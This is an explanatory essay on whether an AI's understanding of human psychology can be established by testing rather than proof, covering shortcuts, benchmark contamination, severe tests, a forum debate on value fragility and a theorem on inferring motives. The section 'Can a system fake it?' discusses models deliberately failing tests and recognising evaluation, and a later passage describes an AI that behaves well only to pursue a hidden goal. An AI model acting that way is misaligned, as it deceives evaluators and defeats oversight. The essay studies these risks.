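# Whether an AI's understanding of human psychology can be established with reasonable certainty without formal proof

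## What has to be established, and what counts as evidence

Understanding human psychology here means having a model of how beliefs, desires and emotions lead people to act that still works in unfamiliar situations. Nearly all adults have such a model. Whether an artificial intelligence can have one, and how anyone could tell, became practical questions with the arrival of language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. People ask these systems how to word an apology or why a colleague has gone quiet. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, also want to know because a system that misunderstands people will probably also misunderstand what they want from it.

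In a forum exchange about AI safety, one commenter granted that no strict proof could show that an AI understands human psychology, but said that suitable tests could make people reasonably certain of it. Reasonable certainty here means confidence that is based on evidence, open to revision, and high enough to act on for a stated purpose. Whether the commenter was right depends on which ability the tests are meant to measure and how strongly their results can support a conclusion.

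### Four things that "understanding people" can mean

Psychologists call the core ability theory of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes it as the skill, which almost everyone past early childhood has, to attribute unobservable mental states to others and use those states to predict and explain what they do.

The everyday phrase "understanding human psychology" covers several abilities. Suppose a nurse loses a promotion to a friend, congratulates her, and then stays away from the party. An observer may be able to name the nurse's state (she is hurt) or predict that she will apply for jobs elsewhere before the summer. To explain her behaviour, the observer must also know that she believes the panel had made up its mind before the interviews, and that she wants to work somewhere that rewards effort. The ward manager may use this knowledge by telling her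 in private, before she resigns, how the panel really decided.

Someone can predict behavior without being able to explain it. An insurer can predict that young men will have more car crashes than their mothers without any view of what goes on in the drivers' heads. *The functions of folk psychology* points out that philosophical debates about "folk psychology", the ordinary person's conception of minds, have assumed that one cognitive mechanism produces both predictions and explanations.

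Such assumptions are riskier still with language models. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. LLAMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the move that beat its prediction, it would have scored about 0.05 points a round less than perfect play. It actually scored 0.97 less, almost the same as a player choosing at random. Riemer and colleagues call predicting an opponent's behavior "literal" theory of mind and adapting to that behavior "functional" theory of mind.

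LLAMA-2 is a weak model by present standards, but newer models show the same split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it as a knowing-doing gap, and *DialToM* (2026) cites two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on which leading models track a character's mental state but fail to carry it over into behaviour. A good score for naming mental states is therefore evidence only that a model can name them, and any broader claim needs a different test.

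None of the four abilities includes sharing people's values. Someone can know what a value leads people to do, fear and forgive without being moved by it. A confidence trickster who sells worthless bonds to a widower understands him very well: his loneliness, his pride in providing for his grandchildren, and the embarrassment that will keep him from telling anyone. The trickster can name these states, use them to predict and explain what the man does, and act on them, without caring about him at all. An AI could likewise understand why people act as they do without caring about them, and only its understanding is at issue here.

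### What a proof delivers, and what evidence delivers

A formal proof deduces a precisely stated property from stated assumptions. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine puts every possible list in order, which testing a sample of lists cannot establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that information entailing a hypothesis raises its probability to 1, where it stays whatever anyone learns later. Evidence that doesn't entail the hypothesis raises or lowers its probability, and later evidence can reverse the change.

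Proving that an AI understands people would first require an exact definition of understanding. "In order" has an exact definition, but "grasps why people act as they do" has none that anyone could put into a proof. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is true of complex problems in general. People have strong intuitions about what a good solution should be able to do but mostly cannot formalise it, which is why they resort to machine learning. Even if somebody wrote down a definition and proved that a system met it, one would still need evidence that the definition had captured understanding.

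People also judge whether other humans understand people without formal proof. Patients choose therapists, and foreign ministries choose negotiators, based on training, reputation and track record. These judgments assume that other people have thoughts at all. What justifies that belief is an old philosophical puzzle, the problem of other minds, because each person knows their own thoughts directly but knows other people's only through what they say and do.

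According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, the traditional case for believing in other minds is an argument from analogy. John Stuart Mill reasoned in 1865 that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and show the outward signs that feelings cause in him. Critics replied that this generalises from a single instance and that nobody could ever check the conclusion. The most widely accepted answer today is inference to the best explanation. On this view, people believe in other minds for much the same reason that physicists believe in electrons, because nothing else explains what they observe as well. Pargetter, who defended this view in 1984, found rival explanations implausible, such as the hypothesis that God controls other people like puppets. Melnyk objected in 1994 that behaviour alone is not enough and that the inference still relies on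 what each of us knows from our own case. Neither argument yields certainty, but few people outside philosophy are troubled by this.

The question is easier for an AI in one respect, since a system could have a usable model of people without feeling anything. But Mill's analogy is close to useless here, because a language model has no body like ours and its humanlike talk has a known cause other than feelings, namely training on human talk. Inference to the best explanation works better, although the rival explanations for a language model are plausible, unlike the outlandish ones for human beings. The question may have appeared in the model's training data, or some feature of the wording may give the answer away. Establishing that an AI understands people consists mostly of ruling out such explanations.

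### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is a way of giving right answers without using the ability under test. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats' eyes barely support colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and the apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour. Similarly, a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

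Tests of theory of mind can also be passed by a shortcut. In a false-belief test, the test-taker has to predict what someone with a false belief will do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a version in which Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. The right answer is that Anne will look in the kitchen, but a system could give that answer knowing only that forks are usually in kitchens. If Anne instead leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, a system using the shortcut will answer wrongly, while one that understands Anne's belief will still answer correctly.

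Geirhos and colleagues propose that researchers should never credit a system with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. They modelled this rule on a maxim that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for animals in 1903. The rule is a sensible default, but a sceptic who applies it must name the shortcut and look for it, since "it may have been a shortcut" could be said of any result.

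A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in the data a model learned from. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the test items. This matters a lot for psychology because textbooks have retold the classic false-belief stories for decades.

Benchmark contamination is a current problem. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers let four base models (models without the further training that makes an assistant) keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its score on that set drops from 91 to 17 if every leaked item counts as wrong. Its score without leakage could be higher than 17, because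 it might have solved some of those problems unaided. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1% of the same set, so contamination should be checked model by model. None of the twenty benchmarks in the study tested theory of mind.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters how a system gets its answers, if the answers are right. Hu and colleagues compare the case to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red. The robot would pass, but this would not be evidence of self-recognition. Hu and colleagues conclude that tests should examine whether the computation behind the behaviour resembles the human one. Riemer and colleagues think that a capability is best defined by the problem it solves, and that if the system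 really does adapt to people, the method makes no practical difference.

The definition at the start of this section falls between the two positions. It excludes the robot, because a stored list of responses is no help in an unfamiliar situation, but it does not require a machine to reason about people by the same steps as a person.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. An intelligence test that mostly rewards a large vocabulary has low construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4%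 came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Using a respected test from human psychology is not enough to establish that an AI understands human psychology. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that an exam needs only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways, and good questions catch all of them. For example, someone who can define a concept clearly can nearly always recognise an example of it. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no human does, the same questions may not detect those misunderstandings.

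"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example of it. The paper reports a failure rate of 55% for recognising examples, but its scale sets pure guessing at 100%, so the models were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the reasoning about exams would still apply to them.

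### How much a passed test is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how far a test result should move an opinion. It is the probability of the result if the system understands human psychology, divided by its probability if the system does not. Multiplying the odds of understanding before the test by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of systems that understand people pass a familiar test, and that 80% of systems that don't understand people also pass because of contamination or a shortcut. A pass is then about 1.2 times as likely from a system that understands as from one that doesn't (95 divided by 80). Now suppose somebody alters the test so that the known shortcuts fail. Of the systems that understand, 90% pass, slightly fewer than before because, as Hu and colleagues warn, harder items also introduce demands unrelated to theory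 of mind. Of the systems that don't understand, 15% pass, which raises the ratio to 6.

| | Familiar test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of systems that understand | 95% | 90% |
| Pass rate of systems that do not | 80% | 15% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | about 1.2 | 6 |
| Probability of understanding after a pass, starting from even odds | 54% | 86% |
| Probability of understanding after a failure, starting from even odds | 20% | 11% |

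Passing the familiar test raises the probability that the model understands by four percentage points. Eleven such passes would be needed to match one pass on the altered test, and only if the tests were independent. They seldom are, because a model whose training data contained one classic story was probably trained on the others too. Failing the familiar test is much more informative than passing it. The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 10% would be at 40% after a pass on the altered test, and could reasonably ask for more evidence.

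The altered test comes closer to what the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls a severe test. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a claim only if the claim passes a test that it would very probably have failed had it been false. A system without understanding fails the familiar test 20% of the time and the altered test 85% of the time. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to software. It treats "this algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict" as a hypothesis and proposes building a test that an algorithm predicting something else would very probably fail.

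Mayo distrusts likelihood ratios on their own, partly because a ratio compares two hypotheses and the truth may be a third. Seeing one white swan is infinitely more probable if 90% of swans are white than if all swans are black, but it is very poor evidence that 90% are white.

The same difficulty applies to "does not understand", because a system can lack understanding in many ways. Suppose the 15% pass rate comes from systems that rely on the old shortcuts, but one in ten of the systems without understanding has seen the altered items and passes as often as those that understand. The pass rate among systems without understanding then rises to 22.5%, and the ratio falls from 6 to 4. If half of them have seen the items, the ratio falls below 2.

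She also objects to selective reporting. An evaluator who tries five altered versions and reports only one that the system passed has run a much weaker test than the write-up suggests. If the attempts are independent, a system that understands nothing has a 56% chance of passing at least one of the five. Readers can allow for this only if the evaluator sets the test in advance and reports every attempt.

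## A forum exchange: testing an AI's grasp of people instead of proving it

The exchange took place in the comments under *On the fragility of values*, a post from the early 2010s on LessWrong, a forum that carried much of the early writing on AI safety. The post is about what happens when programmers write down human values for a powerful AI to pursue and leave one out.

Its argument uses a toy model. Suppose people value a hundred things, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and a number measures how much of each a world contains. A utility function scores every possible world, and the AI acts to make that score as high as it can. The correct function, U, is the smallest of the hundred numbers, so a world scores well only if it has plenty of all hundred things. V is the same function except that it omits autonomy. An AI that maximises V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U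 will be about zero in the world it makes, however high the other 99 numbers are.

A small error added to the finished function does much less harm. Suppose the AI maximises U + W, where W is any mistaken extra term that stays between 0 and 1. The world it picks must score at least as high on U + W as the world that is best by U alone. W can add at most one unit more to the chosen world than to the best one, so the chosen world falls at most one unit of U short. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone is defining them and fairly robust afterwards.

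One commenter pointed out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without anybody maximising it, so a forgotten value might be produced anyway. Another complained that U would block a change that made nearly everything a thousand times better if it made one component very slightly worse, though this is true only if that component was already the lowest. Someone then suggested letting the AI repair the omission itself, and the conversation turned to psychology.

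### How the argument went

The suggestion was to give the AI an extra instruction for its first couple of years. It would have to find out who wrote its utility function, work out what they meant and what they forgot, check with them, and change the function only once they confirmed. An AI running on V would notice that autonomy was missing, guess that the omission was accidental, and ask the people who wrote V.

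One commenter doubted that a system could easily grasp "what they really meant", or that the phrase always makes sense even for humans. The proposer answered that if an AI could not make sense of the question, that failure showed it should not be released. They argued that an AI can be safe only if it understands human psychology, because otherwise people are black boxes to it and the results will be horrible.

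This claim is too strong in general, since a chess program is harmless without understanding people. A later commenter in the thread distinguished dangerous AIs from those that merely can't make the world more fun, and saw some merit in building "boringly safe" ones. But the proposer had in mind an AI with authority to reinterpret its own instructions. The claim is hard to dispute for that AI, because any mistake about what people meant would become part of its goals.

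Someone then asked how likely people were to notice that the AI didn't understand, since it might simply report that it did. The proposer suggested testing it on some simple examples first. The reply was only a link to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, on "positive bias", the habit of testing an idea only on cases where one expects it to hold.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The British psychologist Peter Wason published the classic demonstration of this habit in 1960. He told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. When they felt sure, they announced the rule.

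A typical student guesses "numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, so the student announces that guess as the rule and is wrong, because Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of his 29 students got it right at their first announcement.

The student's three triples fit both rules, so Wason would have said yes to all three whichever rule was true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a hundred more triples of the same kind wouldn't change it. The student could have ruled out "up by two" with a single triple that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 10, because Wason would have said yes.

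The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that trying the expected cases works when the guess is broader than the truth. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers going up by two", the answer to 101, 103, 105 would have been no. The method fails when the truth is broader than the guess.

An examiner who believes that an AI understands people is in much the same position as Wason's student. The examiner asks why a widow is crying at her husband's funeral, and the AI answers that she is grieving. The examiner asks why a boy is smiling at his birthday party, and the AI answers that he is happy about his presents. A system that had only learned which feelings go with which occasions would give the same answers. To distinguish such a system from one that understands people, the examiner needs a case where the occasion suggests the wrong answer. For example, a widow hums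 a dance tune through her husband's funeral because he made her promise that nobody would be gloomy, and she is furious when her brother-in-law asks her to stop.

The proposer was offended by the link. They wrote that nobody in a position to teach psychology to an AI would make so basic a mistake, and that suggesting otherwise was "frankly insulting". This was the weakest point in their case, because Wason's participants were university students, and careful, intelligent people often make the same mistake.

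The proposer then gave a much better version, withdrawing the phrase "simple examples". They said researchers should look for problems where the AI *fails* to predict how humans would feel, gradually raising the difficulty to find the limit of its understanding, and should include abnormal cases it probably would not have learned about otherwise. This comes close to what Mayo calls a severe test, and it answers the objection from the 2-4-6 task, with one gap. Wason's students would have tried 1, 2, 10 if it had occurred to them that the rule might be so loose. An examiner likewise has to think of a rival explanation before designing a case to exclude it, and whoever taught the AI is badly placed to do that. It is better to give the job to someone who expects the system to fail.

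The person who had posted the link still wanted a proof. They told the proposer that one can test only a few things, and that agreement on all of them is not very informative. That is true of a few cases the examiner picked because they came to mind, but it applies less to many cases sampled so that every kind of misunderstanding could show up.

A later comment under *On the fragility of values* questioned how valuable proof is. The commenter said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, favoured writing an AI's values down in advance because this allows a proof of correctness. But people make mistakes in proofs, and the software that checks proofs can have bugs. The approach also requires programmers to get everything right first time. The commenter compared this to memorising a twelve-digit phone number in one go instead of writing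 down each digit as you hear it and letting the other person correct mistakes. People get by with an imperfect understanding of one another in the same way, because when somebody says "that annoys me", the other person stops.

If people can notice an AI's misunderstandings and easily correct them, they can reasonably start using it on modest evidence that it understands human psychology. They need far more evidence before using an AI that acts once, on a large scale and irreversibly.

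### The proposed examination, item by item

The proposer answered the demand for proof by saying they had never claimed a strict proof was possible, only that people could become reasonably certain. They then set out a list of things to examine, and thought that anyone who worked through it was "bound to find any significant misunderstanding". The list dates from before today's language models, and some of it is now badly outdated.

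It begins with a college education in psychology, ethics and philosophy. At the time, an AI that could follow a degree course and answer questions about it would have been astonishing, and the exam would have shown whether it could learn from instruction at all. Language models are trained on textbooks, lecture notes and model answers, so a good mark now mainly shows that they absorbed the material. Mancoridis and colleagues' results show that a correct definition can be weak evidence of understanding. A college education was never a very good test of understanding people anyway. Someone who left school at fourteen may understand people well, and a lecturer who knows the research on attachment may have no idea why his own son has stopped phoning.

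Next the examiner asks for the AI's opinion on famous philosophical problems. These have no agreed answers, so the examiner can mark only the reasoning. A good reply might still show that the AI knows which considerations move people. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Most people would divert it, but most would refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop it, although the number of deaths is the same. An AI that could work this out unaided would know something about people, but so many authors have discussed the case that a language model can reproduce both the verdicts and the usual explanations. The question would be a better test if the examiner invented a new dilemma, asked the AI how people would respond, and then put the dilemma to several hundred people.

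The third item is the best. The examiner shows the AI video clips or abstract scenarios from everyday life and asks why the people in them did what they did. This tests explanation directly, and a clip filmed last week won't be in the AI's training data.

The written scenarios need more care than the clips, because their wording can give the answer away. The Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes how this happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that was supposed to be free of such clues. In one item, the model has to decide whether a roof or a tree needs repairing. People write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a model can pick the likelier word without considering what happened to the house. A scenario in which a man slams a door and the AI has to say that he is angry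 has the same defect.

It can also be unclear who knows the right answer about a person's psychology. Two other commenters in the thread inadvertently showed this when they argued about whether anybody values autonomy for its own sake. A libertarian said that they did, and offered as evidence that two days earlier they had told a seriously ill man they would help him end his life if he wanted to, at the risk of prosecution. The other commenter replied that declared goals are mostly the work of the brain's "P.R. department", that good deeds make good publicity, and that people who convert to libertarianism can convert out of it again. The libertarian accused the other commenter of rejecting reality and left.

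If two people can't agree on one person's motive even when that person is present and answering questions, an examiner can't simply mark an AI's explanation right or wrong. Stopping the clip early partly solves this. In a clip where a woman takes a ring back to the jeweller, argues about the refund, and leaves with the ring still in her pocket, the AI has to explain her behaviour and use that explanation to predict whether she will come back tomorrow and what she will tell her sister. Competing explanations often lead to different predictions, and the rest of the film shows which prediction was right.

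After explaining the people in the clip, the AI has to say what it would have done in their place. If it would have acted differently, it must explain why and how its motives differ from theirs. This could expose a system that assumes everyone wants what it wants, a mistake small children also make. The question is odd for a language model, which has no possessions or family. Its developers have also trained it to give answers that people approve of, so it will probably say that it would have been honest with the jeweller. The examiner can still test what the model says about human motives, but mostly has to take its word about its own.

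The AI then reads every story about malevolent AIs and paperclip maximisers, and comments on them. (A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into more of them.) Its comments could show whether it sees why readers find the ending horrible, and where the machine's interpretation of its instructions diverged from what its makers meant. But a model's training data is likely to include many of these stories and decades of commentary on them, much of it from LessWrong itself, so a sensible comment on a well-known story is now almost no evidence of understanding. A new story written for the test, in which the machine goes wrong in an unfamiliar way, would provide better evidence.

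The last proposed test is a thousand-page thesis on the dangers of AI. When the proposer wrote, length was a test in itself, because no program could keep up a coherent argument for even ten pages, and each page gave a hidden misunderstanding another chance to surface. Programs can now produce long texts easily, but reading them still takes a lot of time, and an examiner who skims will miss a misunderstanding deep in the text. The topic is also a poor choice, because a thesis on the dangers of AI can be excellent on computer security and weapons and hardly touch on why a person would lie to someone they love.

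Oddly, this list makes little use of the better idea the proposer had a few comments earlier. None of the tests get gradually harder or look for abnormal cases. In nearly all of them, the AI writes prose and a human judges whether it sounds right, and a system trained on human prose is good at sounding right. So the claim that the examination is bound to find any significant misunderstanding is wrong. The proposer's earlier principle still holds, and the clips come closest to following it.

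### Can a system fake it?

The question about an AI that claims understanding it doesn't have deserves a better answer than it got. Language models are a concrete example, because they will describe their own abilities fluently whether or not the description is true.

A simple defence against this kind of bluff is to disregard what the system reports about itself and ask it for predictions that can turn out wrong. Suppose a counselling service gives it notes on forty couples and asks which of them will still be attending in three months. A confident or charming answer won't affect who turns up. The system might still do well for a poor reason, such as noticing that couples who live near the clinic keep coming. The examiner has to rule out such shortcuts in the usual way, but they aren't a form of dishonesty.

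A system that understands people can hide this by giving wrong answers on purpose. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe models that sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested, so a model could behave differently during a test.

Recognising a test can help a system answer a familiar question, but it does not give the system an ability it lacks. A model that recognises a false-belief story, for example, may know that the expected answer is the place where the character left the object. Recognising the test does not help with a question whose answer nobody knows yet.

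Hiding ability therefore weakens the evidence from a failed test more than the evidence from a passed one. In the earlier invented example, 90% of systems that understand people passed the altered test, as did 15% of the others. Suppose one in five of the systems that understand people fails on purpose. Their pass rate drops to 72%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls only modestly, from 6 to 4.8. But starting from even odds, the probability that a system that failed does understand people rises from 11% to 25%.

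How much hidden understanding matters depends on what the test is for. The proposer wanted to hold back any AI that did not understand people. For that purpose, an AI that understands people but fails the test is a safe error, because it stays in the laboratory. The same error is unsafe for someone who wants to be sure that an AI is too naive to manipulate people, so they should not be much reassured by a failed test.

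### The argument from general capability

Some people thought the testing unnecessary, at least for the most powerful systems. In essays from 2012 onwards, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued against a standard cautionary tale in which programmers tell a superintelligent AI to make people happy and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He said the AI would have to understand the world extremely well to carry out this plan against human resistance, yet fail to understand what any child knows, that people don't want this and the programmers didn't mean it. Loosemore thought a system that misread people so badly would make equally bad mistakes elsewhere and be too incompetent to threaten anyone.

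Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, replied in 2013 that the AI in the tale may know perfectly well what the programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. He accepted Loosemore's premise that a superintelligent AI would understand people, but the two disagreed about whether that understanding would govern what it did.

The argument from capability provides some evidence that an AI understands people. Human behaviour shapes prices, laws, novels and traffic, so a system that couldn't model people would keep getting those things wrong too. But the argument applies only to a system already known to be extremely capable in all areas. Actual systems are uneven, as LLAMA-2 70B was when it predicted its opponent well but played badly. General capability is a reason to start with, say, 50% confidence that a system understands people, where a sceptic might have started with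 10%. It can't replace the test, because it would justify the same starting confidence in a capable system with a blind spot for people.

### GPT-4 and the dispute of 2023

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, people on both sides of this old disagreement had a working system they could test. Later that year, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI had expected it to be hard to create a function that correctly distinguishes outcomes people value from outcomes they don't, a problem they called value identification. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 could already do this about as well as humans, since it usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether a described outcome is good.

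Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate a summary that put GPT-4's understanding of human values at about the 85th percentile of humans. But his main point was that developers now had a cheap and explicit stand-in for human judgement, which they could use to give an AI feedback during training. In the toy model, they no longer had to list the hundred values by hand and risk leaving out one, such as autonomy.

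Many replies essentially argued that understanding had never been the hard part. They reasoned that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. An AI with a wrong theory of people will make wrong predictions about them, and a reasoning fault that keeps it from learning psychology will probably show up in economics and biochemistry too. But an AI that doesn't care about human welfare need not be worse at any of these subjects.

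One defender of this view imagined developers who want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. They accidentally produce one that wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds for now will let it calculate more digits later. It behaves just as the intended AI would, so training does not select against it.

Others disputed the contrast between beliefs and preferences. One critic pointed out that developers choose what training rewards, so if half of the examples reward decent behaviour, training penalises bad preferences just as it penalises false beliefs. A model that has learned never to lie will be penalised the first time it refuses to lie to a Nazi at the door, and will learn the exception. The dispute about preferences continues, but the question of whether an AI understands people does not depend on its outcome.

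Participants also disagreed about the history. Some remembered that around the time of Yudkowsky's early essays, it was far from obvious that an AI could learn an accurate model of human values before it became dangerous, so understanding those values had been part of the problem. Others remembered the problem as always having been whether an AI would care about those values.

Whoever is right about the past, by 2023 the two camps nearly agreed about how well AI could understand people. Barnett said that GPT-4 judged outcomes about as well as people do, but didn't claim that this solved the problem of getting an AI to act on those judgements. The pessimists held that a sufficiently capable AI would understand human psychology, including morality, and several accepted that GPT-4 was already doing a decent job. Their agreement doesn't establish the point, because the pessimists had nothing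 to lose by conceding it. Their case for danger is just as strong if the AI understands people perfectly. Both camps also relied mostly on their experience of using the model, the kind of evidence that the person with the link had warned about years earlier.

Their agreement was also about something narrower than understanding people. GPT-4 could tell that most patients want to hear the truth from their doctor, but a model that can do this may still not understand why one particular patient has asked her doctor not to tell her the results until after her daughter's wedding. One participant also questioned whether competence with values in text would carry over to a system that has to recognise people and their interests in a fast-changing physical world.

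The claim that reality corrects false beliefs also needs qualifying, because training on text corrects only a language model's predictions of the next word. Training pushes against a wrong idea of why people act only when that idea leads to wrong words. If a crude association between occasions and feelings predicts the words as well as a correct idea would, training leaves it in place, and people will notice it only when they ask about a case it doesn't fit, such as a widow who hums.

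## What mathematics can prove: behaviour alone does not determine motives

The person in the forum exchange who wanted a proof never said what the theorem would be. A proof that an AI is right about why people act would require a mathematical object that represents a person's motive and a rule for when a description of that motive is correct. Mathematicians can easily invent such objects, but showing that they match anything in a person is much harder.

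The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar point in a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He wrote that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under some assumptions, so "provably" safe AI could at most mean AI whose safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He also doubted that anyone could turn everyday notions like safety into a goal precise enough for a proof. Goertzel was writing about an AI's goals, but a proof that an AI understands people would also rest on assumptions about people that may be false.

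### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formally defined what it is to have a motive and proved that behaviour alone does not determine which motive a person has. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. These methods usually assume that people choose well, except perhaps for random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without knowing in advance how rational the person is.

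They describe a person with three terms:

- A policy, written π, gives the action the person takes in every possible situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and blunders.

A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour when p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of choosing would do exactly what this person does. The observer in the theorem already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer cannot provide new information.

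The basic result is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that always returns π meets this condition.

Suppose Ruth takes cake instead of salad in the office canteen. Her sister would say that Ruth cares more about her health than about cake, but gives in when the cake is in front of her. The table compares this account with three others, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The numbers in the sister's account are invented.

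| Account of Ruth | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are |
| Weak-willed (her sister's view) | 0.2 | 0.4 | Picks the highest reward, unless there is something sweet within reach |

All four accounts end with Ruth eating cake. Suppose that she takes the salad whenever her doctor is at the table. The rational account then gives salad a reward of 1, the anti-rational account gives it −1, and the indifferent planner returns "salad". Her sister adds that Ruth is embarrassed to be seen giving in. Each account can be adjusted to fit anything Ruth does, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is always 1, as it was for the triples that Wason's students tried.

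### Why simplicity does not settle it

Most people will find the first three accounts silly and expect some general principle to rule them out. The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

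The argument has two steps. First, running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Second, each degenerate pair can be built by adding very little to that program. For the rational account, the addition assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as a compatible pair can be.

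Suppose, to use invented figures, that the shortest program for everything Ruth would ever do has a million lines, and that each of these conversions takes at most 20. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,980 lines, and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,020.

We cannot even tell from simplicity whether Ruth wants something or wants to avoid it. Suppose we take her sister's account, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses. In this new account, Ruth would rather be ill and reliably fails to get what she wants. It fits her behaviour perfectly and is only a few lines longer than her sister's.

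The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that expresses the sister's account in a single character. The proof assumes a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Under that assumption, differences of a few lines depend more on the choice of language than on Ruth's psychology.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that any sensible account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. A sensible account must specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. It must also include a choice between conflicting interpretations, since Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. The conjecture seems plausible to me, but the theorem is a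 problem even without it, because a near tie in length is enough to prevent us from choosing an account by its simplicity.

Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation simplicity favours. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains behaviour by norms that people have learned, and holds that people construct their preferences from memories, social context and identity. On this view, Ruth may take the cake because that is what one does on a colleague's birthday. The paper argues that Occam's razor favours its theory, since rival theories have to assume both a mechanism that maximises rewards and a set of rewards for every context. Unlike the indifferent planner in the table, the theory explains where the habit came from, but neither attributes the behaviour to a fixed set of wants, which is what researchers on the other side are trying to measure.

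### Three replies

People constantly infer motives from behaviour and often get them right, as Ruth's sister does without effort. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they also rely on shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls normative assumptions. These assumptions let Ruth's sister rule out the possibility that Ruth would rather be ill.

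This reply accepts the theorem but argues that its restriction doesn't apply in practice. The theorem concerns an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to go on, and no person or machine has to work that way. Language models learn from text full of people explaining one another, so a model may well have absorbed many of the assumptions that Ruth's sister uses. Tests are needed to find out whether it has, and they should include unusual situations and more than one culture, because shared assumptions are most reliable in ordinary life among people of similar background.

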